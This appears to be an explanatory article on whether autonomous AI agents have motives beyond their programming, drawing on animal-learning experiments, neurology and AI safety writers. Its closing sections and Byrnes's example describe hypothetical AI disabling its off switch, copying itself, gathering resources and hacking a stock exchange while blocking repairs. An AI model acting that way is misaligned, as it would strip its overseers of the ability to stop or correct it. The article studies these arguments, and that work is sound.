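# Would autonomous AI agents be motivated to act beyond their programmed responses?

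## Reflexes, routines, goals and three meanings of autonomy

An autonomous AI agent is a computer system that works towards a goal over many steps, choosing each step based on the results of earlier ones, with little or no human direction. Examples include self-driving cars and language models that operate other software. People have long asked whether machines would be motivated to act beyond their programmed responses, for example by starting something nobody had asked for or dropping their task for another. Here, a motive is whatever in an agent makes some outcomes count for or against an action. It need not involve feeling, so a chess program that scores positions by the pieces left on the board has a motive whether or not it is conscious.

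The answer depends heavily on what "programmed" and "autonomous" mean. "Programmed" can describe a device whose designer wrote out every response, or a system whose designer wrote only its learning procedure. "Autonomous" can mean working without supervision, having goals of one's own, or deciding what is worth pursuing. A factory robot that runs unattended is autonomous in the first and weakest sense, but few people would say it has goals of its own.

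### Reflex, fixed routine and goal-directed action

A reflex is a response triggered directly by a stimulus, whatever its consequences. A tapped knee jerks again even if the first kick knocked over a lamp. A fixed routine is a sequence of steps that runs the same way even when its result no longer serves any purpose. Designers program such routines into machines, while animals and people learn them. Psychologists call a learned routine a habit, such as driving to the old address after work despite having moved house. Goal-directed action is chosen for its expected result, so it changes when the result loses its value or the action stops producing it.

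Under normal conditions, all of these can look the same. A rat that gets food by pressing a lever may press because it expects the food and wants it, or because the sight of the lever has come to trigger the press without any expectation of food. Watching more rewarded presses will not show which explanation is right, because both predict them.

### The devaluation test

The psychologists Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, separated the two explanations by giving rats an aversion to food they had worked for. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for one kind of food and received a second kind whatever they did. One group then acquired an aversion to the food they had earned, and a control group to the free food. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental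 Chain*, describe the method as letting rats eat sucrose pellets and making them ill with an injection of lithium chloride, repeatedly, until they ate fewer pellets. Finally, the rats got the lever back, but pressing it no longer produced food. Those with an aversion to the food they had earned pressed less than the controls.

The result is convincing because the final test left out the food. If pellets had kept arriving, a rat could have learned during the test that pressing now brought something nasty, and even a rat acting purely from habit would have slowed down. Without pellets, the rat had to combine two things it had learned separately: that pressing brings this food, and that this food is now bad. A bare link between seeing the lever and pressing it contains no record of the food, so the illness could not have weakened it. The drop was not a general effect of having been ill, since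 the controls had been ill too, and a later test confirmed that their aversion was about as strong.

Continued pressing instead suggests habit. Adams later found that rats trained for much longer did not press less after the same treatment, and many psychologists concluded that practice turns goal-directed action into habit. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* reports a gentler version of the test, in which mice first spent 45 minutes drinking their fill of a flavoured liquid. Mice with limited training pressed less after filling up on the flavour they had worked for than after filling up on another. The effect of practice is less reliable in people. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) cites five failed attempts by one research group to create habits in healthy volunteers through very long training.

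The test applies to one particular action, and an animal can combine different kinds of action. Balleine and colleagues taught sixteen thirsty rats to perform two actions in a row, a lever press and a chain pull, for a sugar solution. Half the rats fell ill right after a session with the sugar, and the other half only after an injection six hours later, too late to put them off the taste. In the next day's test, the rats that had fallen ill right away performed the second action, the one closer to the reward, less often than the others, but performed the first just as often. In a further experiment, the first action declined only in rats that had tasted the sugar again after being ill. The researchers attributed the quick change in the second action to the learned pull of cues close to the reward, a simpler process than weighing up a result. Reduced pressing is therefore good evidence of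 goal-directed action, but not proof.

### Machines under the same test

A simple thermostat closes a switch when the temperature falls below a set point. It does this even if the occupants have left for the winter and no longer need the heat, or if someone has cut the wire to the boiler and closing the switch no longer warms anything. This behaviour is a reflex, and turning down the dial changes it only by changing the link between stimulus and response. *Goals Ontology & Dynamics in Mind & Society* (Castelfranchi, 2011) describes a real agent as one for which an unsatisfied goal is the signal to act and a satisfied goal is the signal to stop. A thermostat fits that part of the description, but it lacks the anticipation of possible outcomes that Castelfranchi also requires to regulate the behaviour.

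A robot that lifts, sprays and lowers car doors will spray empty air if the doors stop coming, because it runs a fixed routine. In *Fully autonomous AI*, the philosopher Totschnig observes that assembly-line robots are reliable because engineers have meticulously prepared their surroundings. The robots seldom encounter a situation that their script does not fit.

A planning program, by contrast, passes both halves of the test, because it responds to a change in the value of a result and to a change in what leads to it. Suppose one directs a delivery van. It has a map, a set of possible moves, a prediction of where each move leads, and a score for each end state, and it searches for the sequence of moves with the best score. If a dispatcher sets the score for delivering a certain parcel to zero, the next plan leaves that parcel out, with no retraining. If a bridge closes, the route changes.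 But the dispatcher supplied the scores, so an action can depend entirely on its expected result even when someone else decides what that result is worth.

Language models are harder to classify. Schulz and Scheuber sketch a devaluation test for them. Experimenters would use rewards to train two identical copies of an agent to respond to certain cues, one briefly and the other for much longer. They would then either set the reward to zero without comment or tell the agents that the outcome is now worthless, and test them without feedback. Schulz and Scheuber warn that a task this simple can have many solutions, so experimenters could learn little about the mechanism from behaviour alone. They therefore want experimenters to intervene inside the network as well, by silencing the pathway that links cue to response.

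*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) provides some evidence from a related test. It placed an agent in a grid world, a small map of squares that the agent could see in full, and altered the map in controlled ways. The agent's behaviour was robust to changes that left the task equally difficult, and it could handle goals that were steps to other goals. But objects that looked like goals and were irrelevant to the task also affected its behaviour, which resembles a triggered response more than a chosen one. Failures in such tests are ambiguous, because an agent that fails to reach a goal may still be pursuing it ineffectively.

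### What the code of a learning system settles

Unlike a scripted robot, a learning system has no list of responses in its code. The computer scientist Robin Hill, writing in Communications of the ACM, explains that when a neural network learns what a zebra looks like, the code adds to or subtracts from the weights, the numbers that determine the network's output, based on a numerical comparison. Programmers don't write a description of stripes. They write the procedure for adjusting the weights, and the training material influences the values the weights end up with. Schulz and Scheuber note that even two identical copies of a trained language model can act differently on the same text, because the model draws each word at random from the options its training left open.

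"Beyond its programming" can therefore mean at least three things, and they come apart in practice.

- **Outside its code.** Taken literally, no computer ever acts this way. Every output comes from the code, the weights, the input and the random draws. This is true and settles very little, since people do nothing outside the workings of their nervous systems either.
- **Outside its instructions.** An agent that was asked to correct one file and rewrites four has gone outside its instructions, though its code ran exactly as written.
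- **Outside what its designers foresaw.** Learning systems do this constantly. A Go program that plays a move no expert expected has surprised its makers while doing precisely what they built it to do. Conversely, a company may know from its own tests that its agent occasionally ignores a spending limit. That behaviour is outside the instructions and entirely foreseen.

Hill finds the same confusion in talk of AI "going rogue", which can mean that a system turns against humanity or that it produces undesirable output its programmers did not anticipate. Her example of a harmless surprise is a printer that keeps printing blank pages. Nobody concludes that the printing software is driven to use up all the paper. A motive is only one possible explanation for unforeseen behaviour.

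### Who supplies the goals

Operational autonomy is the ability to pursue a given goal without human guidance. According to Totschnig, this is what engineers usually mean by "autonomy". A self-driving car chooses how to act in traffic, but its goal of driving safely and efficiently from one place to another is fixed. This kind of autonomy comes in degrees. In *Autonomy*, Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe describe designs in which a supervisor increases or reduces an agent's independence, much as an employer gives more freedom to a worker who has earned trust.

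Goal autonomy is the ability to form new goals from motives the agent already has. Castelfranchi (1995), in *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture*, calls this motivational autonomy and distinguishes it from executive autonomy. He treats autonomy as a relation: an agent is autonomous from something, such as the stimuli around it or the other agents it deals with. The van-routing program is largely independent of passing stimuli but has no independence from the dispatcher.

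*A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy* (Luck and d'Inverno, 1995) gives the fullest account of how an agent could get goals of its own. It defines an agent as an object with at least one goal, which may exist only in somebody else's mind. A coffee cup standing unused on a table is just an object, with certain features and things it can do. Once it holds someone's coffee, it becomes an agent because it serves that person's goal. Few people would call a cup an agent, but the broad definition raises a problem, because if every agent gets its goals from another agent, there is no source for the first goal.

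Luck and d'Inverno stop the regress with agents that generate goals from motivations. A motivation in their sense is a desire or preference that can give rise to goals without itself being a state of affairs to bring about. Greed, for instance, describes no particular state of the world. Robbing a bank does, and greed may produce the goal of robbing one. In their formal model an autonomous agent is an agent with at least one motivation, and its motivations enter into the choice of every action. Simplified, the difference is:

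$$\text{agent: } (\text{goals}, \text{percepts}, \text{environment}) \to \text{actions}$$

$$\text{autonomous agent: } (\text{motivations}, \text{goals}, \text{percepts}, \text{environment}) \to \text{actions}$$

Two agents with the same goals in the same surroundings can thus behave differently if their motivations differ.

Luck and d'Inverno's worked example is a robot that fits tyres on a production line. It has three motivations, which they call achievement (fitting tyres), hunger (keeping up its power level) and self-preservation (avoiding breakdowns). These are standing drives that keep producing goals. When the battery runs low, the robot may replace the goal of attaching the next tyre with the goal of recharging. When it is close to overheating, it forms the goal of pausing. Nobody orders either action at that moment, so the robot goes beyond any instruction it has received while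 still acting only on the drives its designers installed. Luck and d'Inverno count it as autonomous because its goals arise inside it. They do not count ordinary programs as autonomous, because those have goals only in the way the cup does. They do not explain exactly how a motivation turns into a goal.

An installed drive is not necessarily just a more general instruction. If an outside origin disqualified a motive, most human motives would be disqualified too. Nobody chose to be born liking sugar, for example, but people don't usually conclude that eating it is someone else's goal. Castelfranchi's 2011 list of where goals come from groups engineered motives with evolved ones, as inborn or given.

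Full autonomy is the ability to decide one's own final goals. The tyre robot lacks it because nothing in its design would let it conclude that tyres are unimportant. Totschnig takes the idea from Kant's phrase about giving oneself the law and argues, against the predominant view, that a machine with a general understanding of the world might become fully autonomous.

A final goal is what an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is what it pursues because it helps with something else. In Castelfranchi's formulation, the value of the means derives from the value of the end, so the devaluation test can also distinguish these two kinds of goal. Two tyre-fitting robots might both recharge when their batteries run low, one only to fit more tyres and the other because it has the hunger drive. They may behave identically for years. If tyres then stop mattering, the first robot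 has no further reason to recharge, while the second keeps recharging even with no work to do. Until then, an observer who saw a robot leave the line to recharge could not tell whether it had a motive besides its job. An agent needs only operational autonomy to form an instrumental goal, since the end can still come from outside.

### How a language-model agent runs

A language model by itself is a set of weights that turns a text into probabilities for the next word. Running it repeatedly produces a reply, and no computation happens in the model between one reply and the next.

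The harness is the software that turns a model into an agent. It prompts the model, runs its tool calls, stores its memory and restarts it. At the start of a session, the harness assembles the context, which is all the text the model will read. The system prompt usually comes first, with standing instructions about the agent's role, tools and limits, followed by the user's task. The model then writes either an answer or a tool call, which is a request in an agreed format to do something like search the web or run a program. The harness carries out the request, adds the result to the context and runs the model again. This loop continues until the model replies without a tool call or the harness reaches a limit on steps, time or cost.

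When a session ends, everything in the context is lost, and only what training put into the weights remains. Schulz and Scheuber call a new conversation with nothing carried over a "fresh start". Many harnesses therefore keep memory files, which are notes that the model writes during one session and the harness places in the context of the next. An agent that notes on Monday that an index still needs finishing can resume the work on Tuesday, although its weights have not changed. Harnesses can also schedule wake-ups, in which a timer opens a new session every hour or every morning, perhaps with an instruction to check the inbox or with little more than the date.

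An AI agent can work for days without a word from anyone if its model runs in a loop with a timer and a memory file. The model still computes only when something calls it, but the timer can make the call. People often dismiss the question of whether agents would be motivated to act beyond their programmed responses on the grounds that AI acts only when prompted. *Motivation in AI*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong that uses GPT-4 as its example, says that such systems receive commands, can do nothing on their own, and have prompts as their only source of motivation. This is a fair description of a chat window, where the product's harness runs the same model once per message, so it replies once and waits.

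If every input counts as a prompt, including the timer's message, the claim no longer distinguishes machines from animals, which also receive constant input from their surroundings and their own bodies. The post moves toward this broad definition when it allows that pressure from the environment would technically count as a prompt. It is more useful to ask what the input contributes. A wake-up message that says to check the inbox supplies both an occasion to act and a task. A message that gives only the date supplies just the occasion, so the direction has to come from the weights, the system prompt and any notes from earlier sessions. Researchers have begun to run agents in roughly this condition, with tools, a loop and no task.

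## The view that intelligence supplies no motives

An agent with tools, a loop and no task might do nothing. A route planner with no destination has no basis for choosing one route over another, however good its map is. Many scientists think the same is true of any intelligent machine. It could understand the world better than any person does and still have no motive to change it, because knowing what an action would cause is different from caring whether that happens.

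### Lovelace and Turing on originality

This view is older than the electronic computer. In 1843 the mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that the engine could not originate anything and could do only what people knew how to order it to do.

The computer scientist Alan Turing replied in 1950 that Lovelace had described the machine she knew, and that her remark did not rule out a machine that learns. He also considered two stronger claims that people drew from it. One is that a machine can never do anything really new. Turing doubted that people could meet this standard, since nobody can be certain that their own original work did not develop from something a teacher taught them. The other is that a machine can never surprise anyone. Turing said that machines often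 surprised him, usually because he had been careless in working out what they would do. A programmer can know every rule in a program without knowing what the rules will produce together. People who think such surprise is impossible overlook this because they assume that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it.

Turing came closer to the question of motive when he suggested that a machine might respond to an idea from outside and then fall quiet, like a piano string struck by a hammer. It might instead resemble a nuclear reactor, where a neutron from outside sets off a disturbance. In a small reactor the disturbance dies away, but above a critical size it keeps growing. Turing thought that most human minds are below the critical size and asked whether anyone could build a machine above it.

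Such a machine would do much more with a single input, but it would still need the input. The comparison also doesn't explain why the machine would pursue one of its ideas and drop another. Turing gave good reasons to think that a machine can produce things nobody foresaw, but someone could accept those reasons and still believe that the machine doesn't care what happens.

### Wiener and Samuel on whether machines have a will

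Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), rejected the popular belief that machines can produce only what people put into them. His paper in *Science*, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), relied mainly on checkers-playing programs as evidence. The simplest kind scores each possible move using fixed weights for factors such as pieces won or lost and the freedom of pieces to move. A learning program also studies its record between games and adjusts the weights to those that best match the games it won. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of this, a program could clearly outplay the person who wrote it. It still considered only the factors on its programmer's list, but it had set their weights itself.

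Wiener worried most about speed. If a machine acts faster than people can follow, they may find out too late that they should have stopped it. A bottle factory that runs for maximum productivity could bankrupt its owner with bottles he cannot sell before he realises he should have halted production six months earlier. Wiener therefore concluded that people had better be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want.

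Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written a checkers program that learned to beat him, replied in Science four months later. In a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine "does not possess a will", and that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from them under rules the programmer specified. He thought anyone who disagreed must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people act as mechanically as machines.

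The two men disagreed less about motives than this suggests. Wiener did not claim that machines had purposes of their own, and the bottle factory can ruin its owner without having a will. Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, quotes an earlier statement by Wiener, from 1952, that traces the danger of machines to "our own stupidities and shortcomings" and not to an independent will. Samuel nevertheless thought Wiener's later fears almost paranoid and largely unjustified.

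Samuel made an important concession in allowing machines "subsidiary intentions," which are goals that nobody stated but that serve a stated goal. Later writers call these instrumental goals, and Samuel said little about how far they could go. His choice between magic and illusion also leaves out the common view that the human will is real and has physical causes. If that view is right, showing that a machine works mechanically is not enough to show that it has no will.

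One of Wiener's remarks challenges the view that intelligence supplies no motives. He wrote that slaveholders wanted slaves who were both intelligent and subservient, but that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together. He imagined a clever Greek philosopher who was enslaved by a less intelligent Roman and ended up dominating his master. But the philosopher had human wants before he was enslaved. His intelligence helped him get what he wanted, and the example doesn't show that it gave him those wants.

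### Dominance as an evolved trait

The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks that fears of a robot uprising confuse intelligence with motivation. In *We're told to fear robots* (Popular Science, 2018), adapted from his book *Enlightenment Now*, he defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal. The goal itself comes from elsewhere. Human reasoning comes with goals such as dominating rivals and amassing resources because it evolved by natural selection, a competitive process. A designer could leave those goals out. Pinker gives the example of shmoos, comic-strip creatures that use their considerable ingenuity to barbecue themselves for people to eat. He also notes that jet planes fly better than eagles, yet nobody expects them to swoop down and seize cattle.

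In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun argue that intelligence does not create a drive to dominate, any more than horns do. They point to animals whose sexes differ much more in dominance-seeking than they plausibly do in intelligence. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, while males frequently fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. Female orangutans do not seek dominance either, but competing males occasionally fight over them. Zador and LeCun suggest that dominance-seeking is more closely related to testosterone than to intelligence. They add that AI systems did not go through natural selection and had no need to evolve a survival instinct, so their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

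These examples are good evidence that intelligence alone doesn't produce a drive to dominate. They are weaker evidence that an intelligent system could want nothing, because every animal in the comparison wants something. A female elephant that has no interest in rank still looks for food and protects her calf. The examples fit the orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. A companion post to *The Selfish Machine*, a paper on natural selection and AI, goes further, saying that two equally smart entities could have totally different aims, or one could have none and sit idle.

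Pinker also points out that no AI program had made a move toward taking over its lab. By his own account, though, the programs of the time were narrow. A captioning program described an impending plane crash as an airplane parked on the tarmac, and a game-playing program failed when the scoring rules changed slightly. Such programs could not have planned a takeover whatever their motives, so their not trying is little evidence about more capable agents.

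If intelligence supplies no motive to dominate, it supplies no motive to be kind or obedient either. Pinker dismisses the scenario in which an AI told to maintain the water level behind a dam floods a town, partly because interpreting what a speaker means is part of intelligence. But on his own distinction between thinking and wanting, a system could understand that its owner doesn't want the town flooded and still have no reason to act on that knowledge unless someone gave it one. His separate argument, that people would test such a system before trusting it with a dam, doesn't have this problem.

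### Selection for tasks and selection for survival

Engineers select AI systems too, keeping those that work and discarding the rest. In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, Eric Drexler (2025) argues that this selection does not produce the drives that evolution did. Natural selection acts on whole organisms. An animal that dies before reproducing leaves no descendants, so self-preservation is a precondition for everything else that evolution produces. On Drexler's account, every mental ability in animals exists because it supported behaviour that helped them survive and reproduce.

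In machine learning, selection acts on parts of the development process. Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its errors on training tasks. Researchers also choose network designs that learn efficiently, training procedures that reliably produce useful systems, and data that produces the behaviour they want. None of these choices normally rewards a system for continuing to exist. Even a failed intermediate version is useful, because the next training step starts from its weights, whereas an animal that dies before reproducing passes on no genes.

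Drexler adds that an AI system often has no lasting individual to preserve. A single product may use dozens of models that start up for a brief task and then stop. Many copies of a system may also share updates based on what each encountered. Knowledge and skills then carry over even if a particular copy does not survive.

Drexler calls the typical result responsive agency, meaning that a system applies its intelligence when someone gives it a prompt or a role. He compares AI systems to domestic animals, which people bred for traits, such as docility and productivity, that make them less fit for the wild. He also questions how people use instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same instrumental goals. He points out that the claim applies only to systems that act on final goals, and that a system can reason about a goal without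 pursuing it.

Drexler accepts that AI systems could develop self-preserving behaviour. It could come from trial-and-error training, imitation of people in the training data, designs that maintain goals over time, or economic pressure. He calls this contingent agency and thinks people can prevent or change it, because it depends on particular design choices. He thinks even trial-and-error training has limited effects, since training a system to win a game does not teach it to want to play often, or at all. He worries more about systems that become very good at pleasing people and harm them in the process, as social media feeds have done by maximising engagement.

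Drexler's argument is convincing about what training doesn't automatically reward, but less reassuring if customers want the features he treats as optional, such as an agent that keeps working towards a goal for weeks. Domestic animals also show that selection for usefulness can strengthen a drive. Shepherds bred collies to herd sheep, and many collies will try to herd ducks or children unprompted.

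People could also lose control over which AI systems are kept. *The Selfish Machine* considers whether natural selection could give AI systems the selfishness and hunger for power that it gave animals. It argues that as long as people decide which systems to keep, AI development looks more like domestication and need not produce selfish traits. Systems that reproduced and competed without human supervision would be much more dangerous.

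*Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, a post on LessWrong, raises a different objection. To complete a long task in an unpredictable world, a system has to keep working towards the same result whenever something blocks it. The post calls this wanting in a behavioural sense and makes no claim about feelings. In the discussion, one participant objects that he can devise a plan to destroy the world without wanting to destroy it. The reply is that this shows only that he can plan without wanting that particular outcome, not that he can plan without wanting anything at all. A person who writes such a plan still has some reason for doing so, perhaps to win an argument.

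According to the same discussion, language models don't seem to have preferences that stay coherent over time unless someone uses a prompt or harness to try to give them some. This concession is compatible with much of what Drexler says about current systems. The remaining disagreement is about whether the wanting needed for a long task stays within that task, and Drexler's side is most likely to be right about tasks with clear limits.

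### Hawkins on the brain as a map

The anatomy of the brain may provide more direct evidence that understanding and motivation are separate. In *A Thousand Brains* (2021), Jeff Hawkins, co-founder of the research company Numenta, divides the human brain into an "old brain" and the neocortex. He thinks the neocortex learns a model of the world, while older areas supply drives such as hunger and fear.

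Hawkins has several reasons for thinking that the neocortex runs one general learning procedure. Its circuits look much alike in the regions for vision, touch and language. It also expanded within a few million years, which was probably too little time for evolution to invent many complex abilities but enough to make more copies of the same circuit. Blind people use their visual cortex for other purposes. Humans can also write computer programs, which evolution could not have prepared them for. If he is right, engineers could copy the learning procedure without copying the drives.

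In his example, the old brain produces hunger. The neocortex then recalls two places where the person has found food before, one along a river and the other across a field where tigers live, and presents both neutrally. The old brain associates tigers with danger and releases chemicals that stop the person from crossing the field.

Hawkins compares the neocortex to a map, which people can use for good or ill but which "has no motivations on its own". He thinks an intelligent machine would have motives only if its designers deliberately added them. He doubts that anyone would build a machine that accepted its first request and ignored every later one, or that such a machine could seize enough resources to prevent people from stopping it.

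Many neuroscientists would object to the anatomy, because birds and reptiles have a brain structure closely related to the neocortex, and older parts of the human brain also contribute to thought. Drives that depend on understanding, such as many people's desire to be popular, are a harder problem. On Hawkins's account, this desire would have to come from the old brain, which can't understand enough to know whether a person is popular. The neocortex can work that out, but it has no motives. Nobody has a good explanation of how the two would combine to make a person care about popularity. One response is to doubt that knowledge and motivation belong to separate parts of the brain.

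### Patients who act when prompted

Some patients with brain damage keep their intelligence but lose their initiative. In the early 1980s, the French neurologist Dominique Laplane and his colleagues described people with damage to the basal ganglia, groups of cells deep in the brain that help select and start actions. Left alone, these patients could sit for long periods doing nothing. They had few or no problems with movement, and could reason normally and carry out tasks when someone prompted them.

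Neurologists call this condition auto-activation deficit or loss of psychic self-activation. *Cognitive, Emotional, and Auto-Activation Dimensions of Apathy in Parkinson's Disease* describes it as a gap between what patients do spontaneously and what they do in response to external stimuli. *Apathy in Parkinson's Disease* likewise reports a reduced response to internal stimuli. A patient who doesn't get up to make lunch when hungry may do so when a relative suggests it.

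The neurologists Richard Levy and Bruno Dubois treat auto-activation deficit as one of three forms of apathy, which they define as a reduction in voluntary, purposeful, self-generated behaviour. The other two forms involve problems with planning or with emotion. According to *Neurobehavioral Initiation and Motivation Problems After Acquired Brain Injury*, Levy and Dubois link auto-activation deficit to damage on both sides of the brain, either in the inner part of the globus pallidus (one of the basal ganglia) or in part of the thalamus. Damage to an area towards the top and middle of the frontal lobes may also cause it. They link the planning form to different areas, mainly at the sides of the frontal lobes.

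Levy and Dubois suggest that the basal ganglia normally amplify a signal that helps select a thought or action and pass it to the prefrontal cortex. After the damage, the signal is too weak to start the action. The patient can still respond emotionally to a situation, but the connection between a reward and the behaviour that would bring it no longer works properly.

*Dopamine reverses reward insensitivity in apathy following globus pallidus lesions* (Adam, Leff and colleagues, 2013) describes a rare patient who became profoundly apathetic after small areas of damage on both sides of the basal ganglia. In two tests in which the patient made decisions with eye movements, rewards had unusually little influence on the patient's responses. Treatment that acted on the brain's system for dopamine, a chemical messenger with an important role in motivation, reversed this insensitivity. This suggests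 that the patient's problem was more than a difficulty with movement.

Riveros, Bakchine and colleagues (2019), in *Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation*, report a patient with loss of psychic self-activation whose cognition and motivation did not recover together. A single case can't establish how common such a separation is, but it shows that one is possible. This patient and Laplane's are much closer than elephants or shmoos to being examples of intelligence without initiative.

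A chatbot looks similar to these patients at first. It may solve a difficult problem when someone asks and then do nothing until the next message. The patients show that a mind can reason well on request and still make few plans and start very little by itself. Anyone who assumes that a sufficiently intelligent machine must have plans of its own has to explain these cases.

But a patient who sits still for an hour is awake and has an active brain. A chatbot's model computes nothing between messages, so its silence reveals little about its motives. A closer comparison is with a model that a timer runs repeatedly without giving it a task. Such an agent resembles the patient if it does nothing useful with its opportunities to act, but not if it starts a project.

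The patients also learned to reason before they were injured, while driven by hunger, curiosity and ambition. Their cases show that intelligence can outlast much of a person's initiative, but not whether it could have developed without drives. Language models are better evidence on this point because they acquire many abilities by predicting text, without needing food or company, though people with drives wrote that text.

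The patients may also still want some things. According to Levy and Dubois, they can still react emotionally and they respond to requests, so something must move them to act on a request. In a language model, training does this by making a helpful answer more likely. The patients are therefore good evidence that intelligence doesn't guarantee initiative, but they don't show that a mind can act without any motives.

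### Byrnes on the drives that builders must add

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes accepts much of Hawkins's theory but divides the brain differently, into parts that learn from scratch and parts, such as the hypothalamus and brainstem, that steer the learning. The learning parts include the neocortex but also the hippocampus and other older structures. Byrnes agrees that intelligence and goals are separate, but he disagrees that this makes intelligent machines safe, because a machine with no motives would also be of little use.

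Hawkins makes a similar point himself, saying that nobody would want to send robotic construction workers to Mars and find them lying in the sun all day. The robots need something that ranks building above lying around. Byrnes describes a design with a learner that comes up with ideas and a "judge" that marks them as good or bad. The judge has to be fairly simple, because if it needed to understand the world, it would be another intelligent machine in need of motives.

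A simple judge has trouble with complicated work. Suppose the robots need a machine to produce oxygen, the machine needs a gear, and the gear needs a lubricant. The judge has no concept of a lubricant, so it can't directly distinguish a good plan for making one from a bad plan. Byrnes proposes letting value spread backwards from a goal to the steps towards it. If the judge already marks a Mars colony as good, and the learner represents an oxygen machine as a way to get one, the judge marks the oxygen machine as good too. The gear and the lubricant can be marked as good in the same way. The robots can then work on the lubricant without retracing the whole chain of reasons each time. Byrnes thinks that human brains do something similar, but he doesn't know how builders would get the judge to mark a Mars colony as good in the first place.

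The builders could make a mistake at either stage. The judge's rule might not match what they want. Byrnes imagines an AI running a company whose shareholders sue until the judge treats only a higher share price as good. The AI makes sound business decisions for a year or two. As it learns more, it finds that it could hack the stock exchange to push the recorded price up without limit, and it starts trying to stop anyone from fixing the exchange's computers. It does this to raise the share price and doesn't need an inborn desire for power.

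Even when the judge's rule is right, the stored marks can mislead the machine, because it learned them in earlier situations that may differ from the current one. In terms of the devaluation test, a robot might keep making lubricant after the reason for making it had disappeared, because the lubricant still had a good mark of its own.

Hawkins expects designers to build in safeguards, much as his car brakes when it detects an obstacle, even if the driver is pressing the accelerator. Byrnes considers this a reasonable start on a problem that is unsolved and may have no solution. A car's safety system has to detect an obstacle and brake, while a general safeguard for an intelligent machine would have to recognise harm in plans its designers never imagined. A machine also needs a motive to accept a new request, since understanding the request gives it no reason to drop what it is doing. Its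 builders would have to supply that motive and make it outweigh the value the machine gives to its current task.

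## The view that almost any goal leads to actions nobody specified

Robots building a Mars colony may end up making lubricant that nobody asked for. Samuel would have called this a "subsidiary intention" and seen no harm in it. Since 2008, though, several computer scientists and philosophers have argued that such instrumental goals lead to a much wider range of actions than he expected. In their view, an agent could gather money or disable its own off switch without feeling greed or fear of death. It would need only a goal, a way to predict the effects of its actions, and the freedom to act on its predictions.

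### From a chess robot to a coffee robot

The computer scientist Omohundro (2008) imagined a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. He predicted that, unless its designers took special precautions, it would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone else's safety.

All of these predictions come from comparing futures by how much good chess they contain. The robot has a reason to stop people from turning it off, because it would then play no more chess. A copy on another machine could keep playing if somebody unplugged the original. More computing power would let the robot look further ahead in each game, and money would buy that power. The robot doesn't have to value survival or wealth for its own sake. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, writes that his nine-year-old nephew easily understood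 this argument, while some members of his lecture audiences stood up and screamed at him.

Omohundro called these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Bostrom (2012) thinks the word is misleading because it suggests an urge that willpower has to resist. He points out that nobody has a drive to fill out a tax return, yet most people have good reason to do it. The chess robot would lose interest in its off switch if chess stopped mattering to it, just as people would stop filing returns if the government abolished the tax.

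Bostrom generalized the idea into instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals tend to share some instrumental goals. For example, more computers could help both an agent that counts grains of sand and one that calculates digits of pi. Bostrom's list of shared instrumental goals includes staying in operation, improving one's own thinking, developing better technology and acquiring resources. It also includes keeping one's present final goals, although *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* denies that rationality requires this.

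Stuart Russell, another computer scientist, later made the argument with a simpler example. Someone asks a robot to fetch coffee. The robot works out that it can't fetch the coffee if somebody switches it off on the way, so it has a reason to disable the switch before it leaves, even though its owner said nothing about the switch. Unlike Omohundro's robot, it has only one small task, not a goal that lasts for years.

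### What the argument assumes

The coffee robot has a reason to interfere with its off switch only if it is a planner, meaning that it chooses actions for their expected results. A robot that runs a fixed routine, walking to the café and back along the same path, could pass its off switch every day for years without touching it.

To resist being switched off, an agent must also be able to include the switch in its predictions. *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"*, a blog post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems research project at Utrecht University, objects that a chess program searches only the positions that can arise on a board. The post argues that the program's goal has no meaning outside that search, so more computing power would never lead it to consider threatening its opponent or guarding its plug. It accepts that a program whose search covered the wider world could find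 such tactics, but says that people would then have put those tactics there.

This objection is a good reason not to worry about ordinary chess programs, but it is less reassuring about a robot that moves around a building or a language-model agent that can type any command into a computer. Language models are also trained on a great deal of text about servers, operators and shutdowns. Designers who want an agent to handle unexpected problems usually have to let it consider actions they haven't listed, and some of those actions may involve its own controls.

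The benefit of tampering with the switch must also outweigh any loss it causes. Suppose the owner switches the coffee robot off on one trip in twenty, and the robot scores 1 for a delivery and 0 for a failure. It averages 0.95 if it leaves the switch alone and 1 if it disables the switch. But if disabling the switch takes so long that the coffee goes cold, and a cold coffee scores only 0.9, the robot does better by leaving the switch alone. Tampering would be even less attractive if the owner checked the switch and threw out any robot that had tampered with it.

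Bostrom allows for such costs. An agent with access to reliable experts may have little use for more intelligence of its own, and rivals of similar strength may already hold the resources it wants. He gives the example of the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, then attaches itself permanently and digests part of its own brain.

Finally, Bostrom's argument for self-preservation assumes that the agent's goal extends some way into the future. The agent has this reason to protect itself only until its goal is complete. The coffee robot has a reason to stay on until it hands over the cup, while the chess robot has one indefinitely because there is always another game to play.

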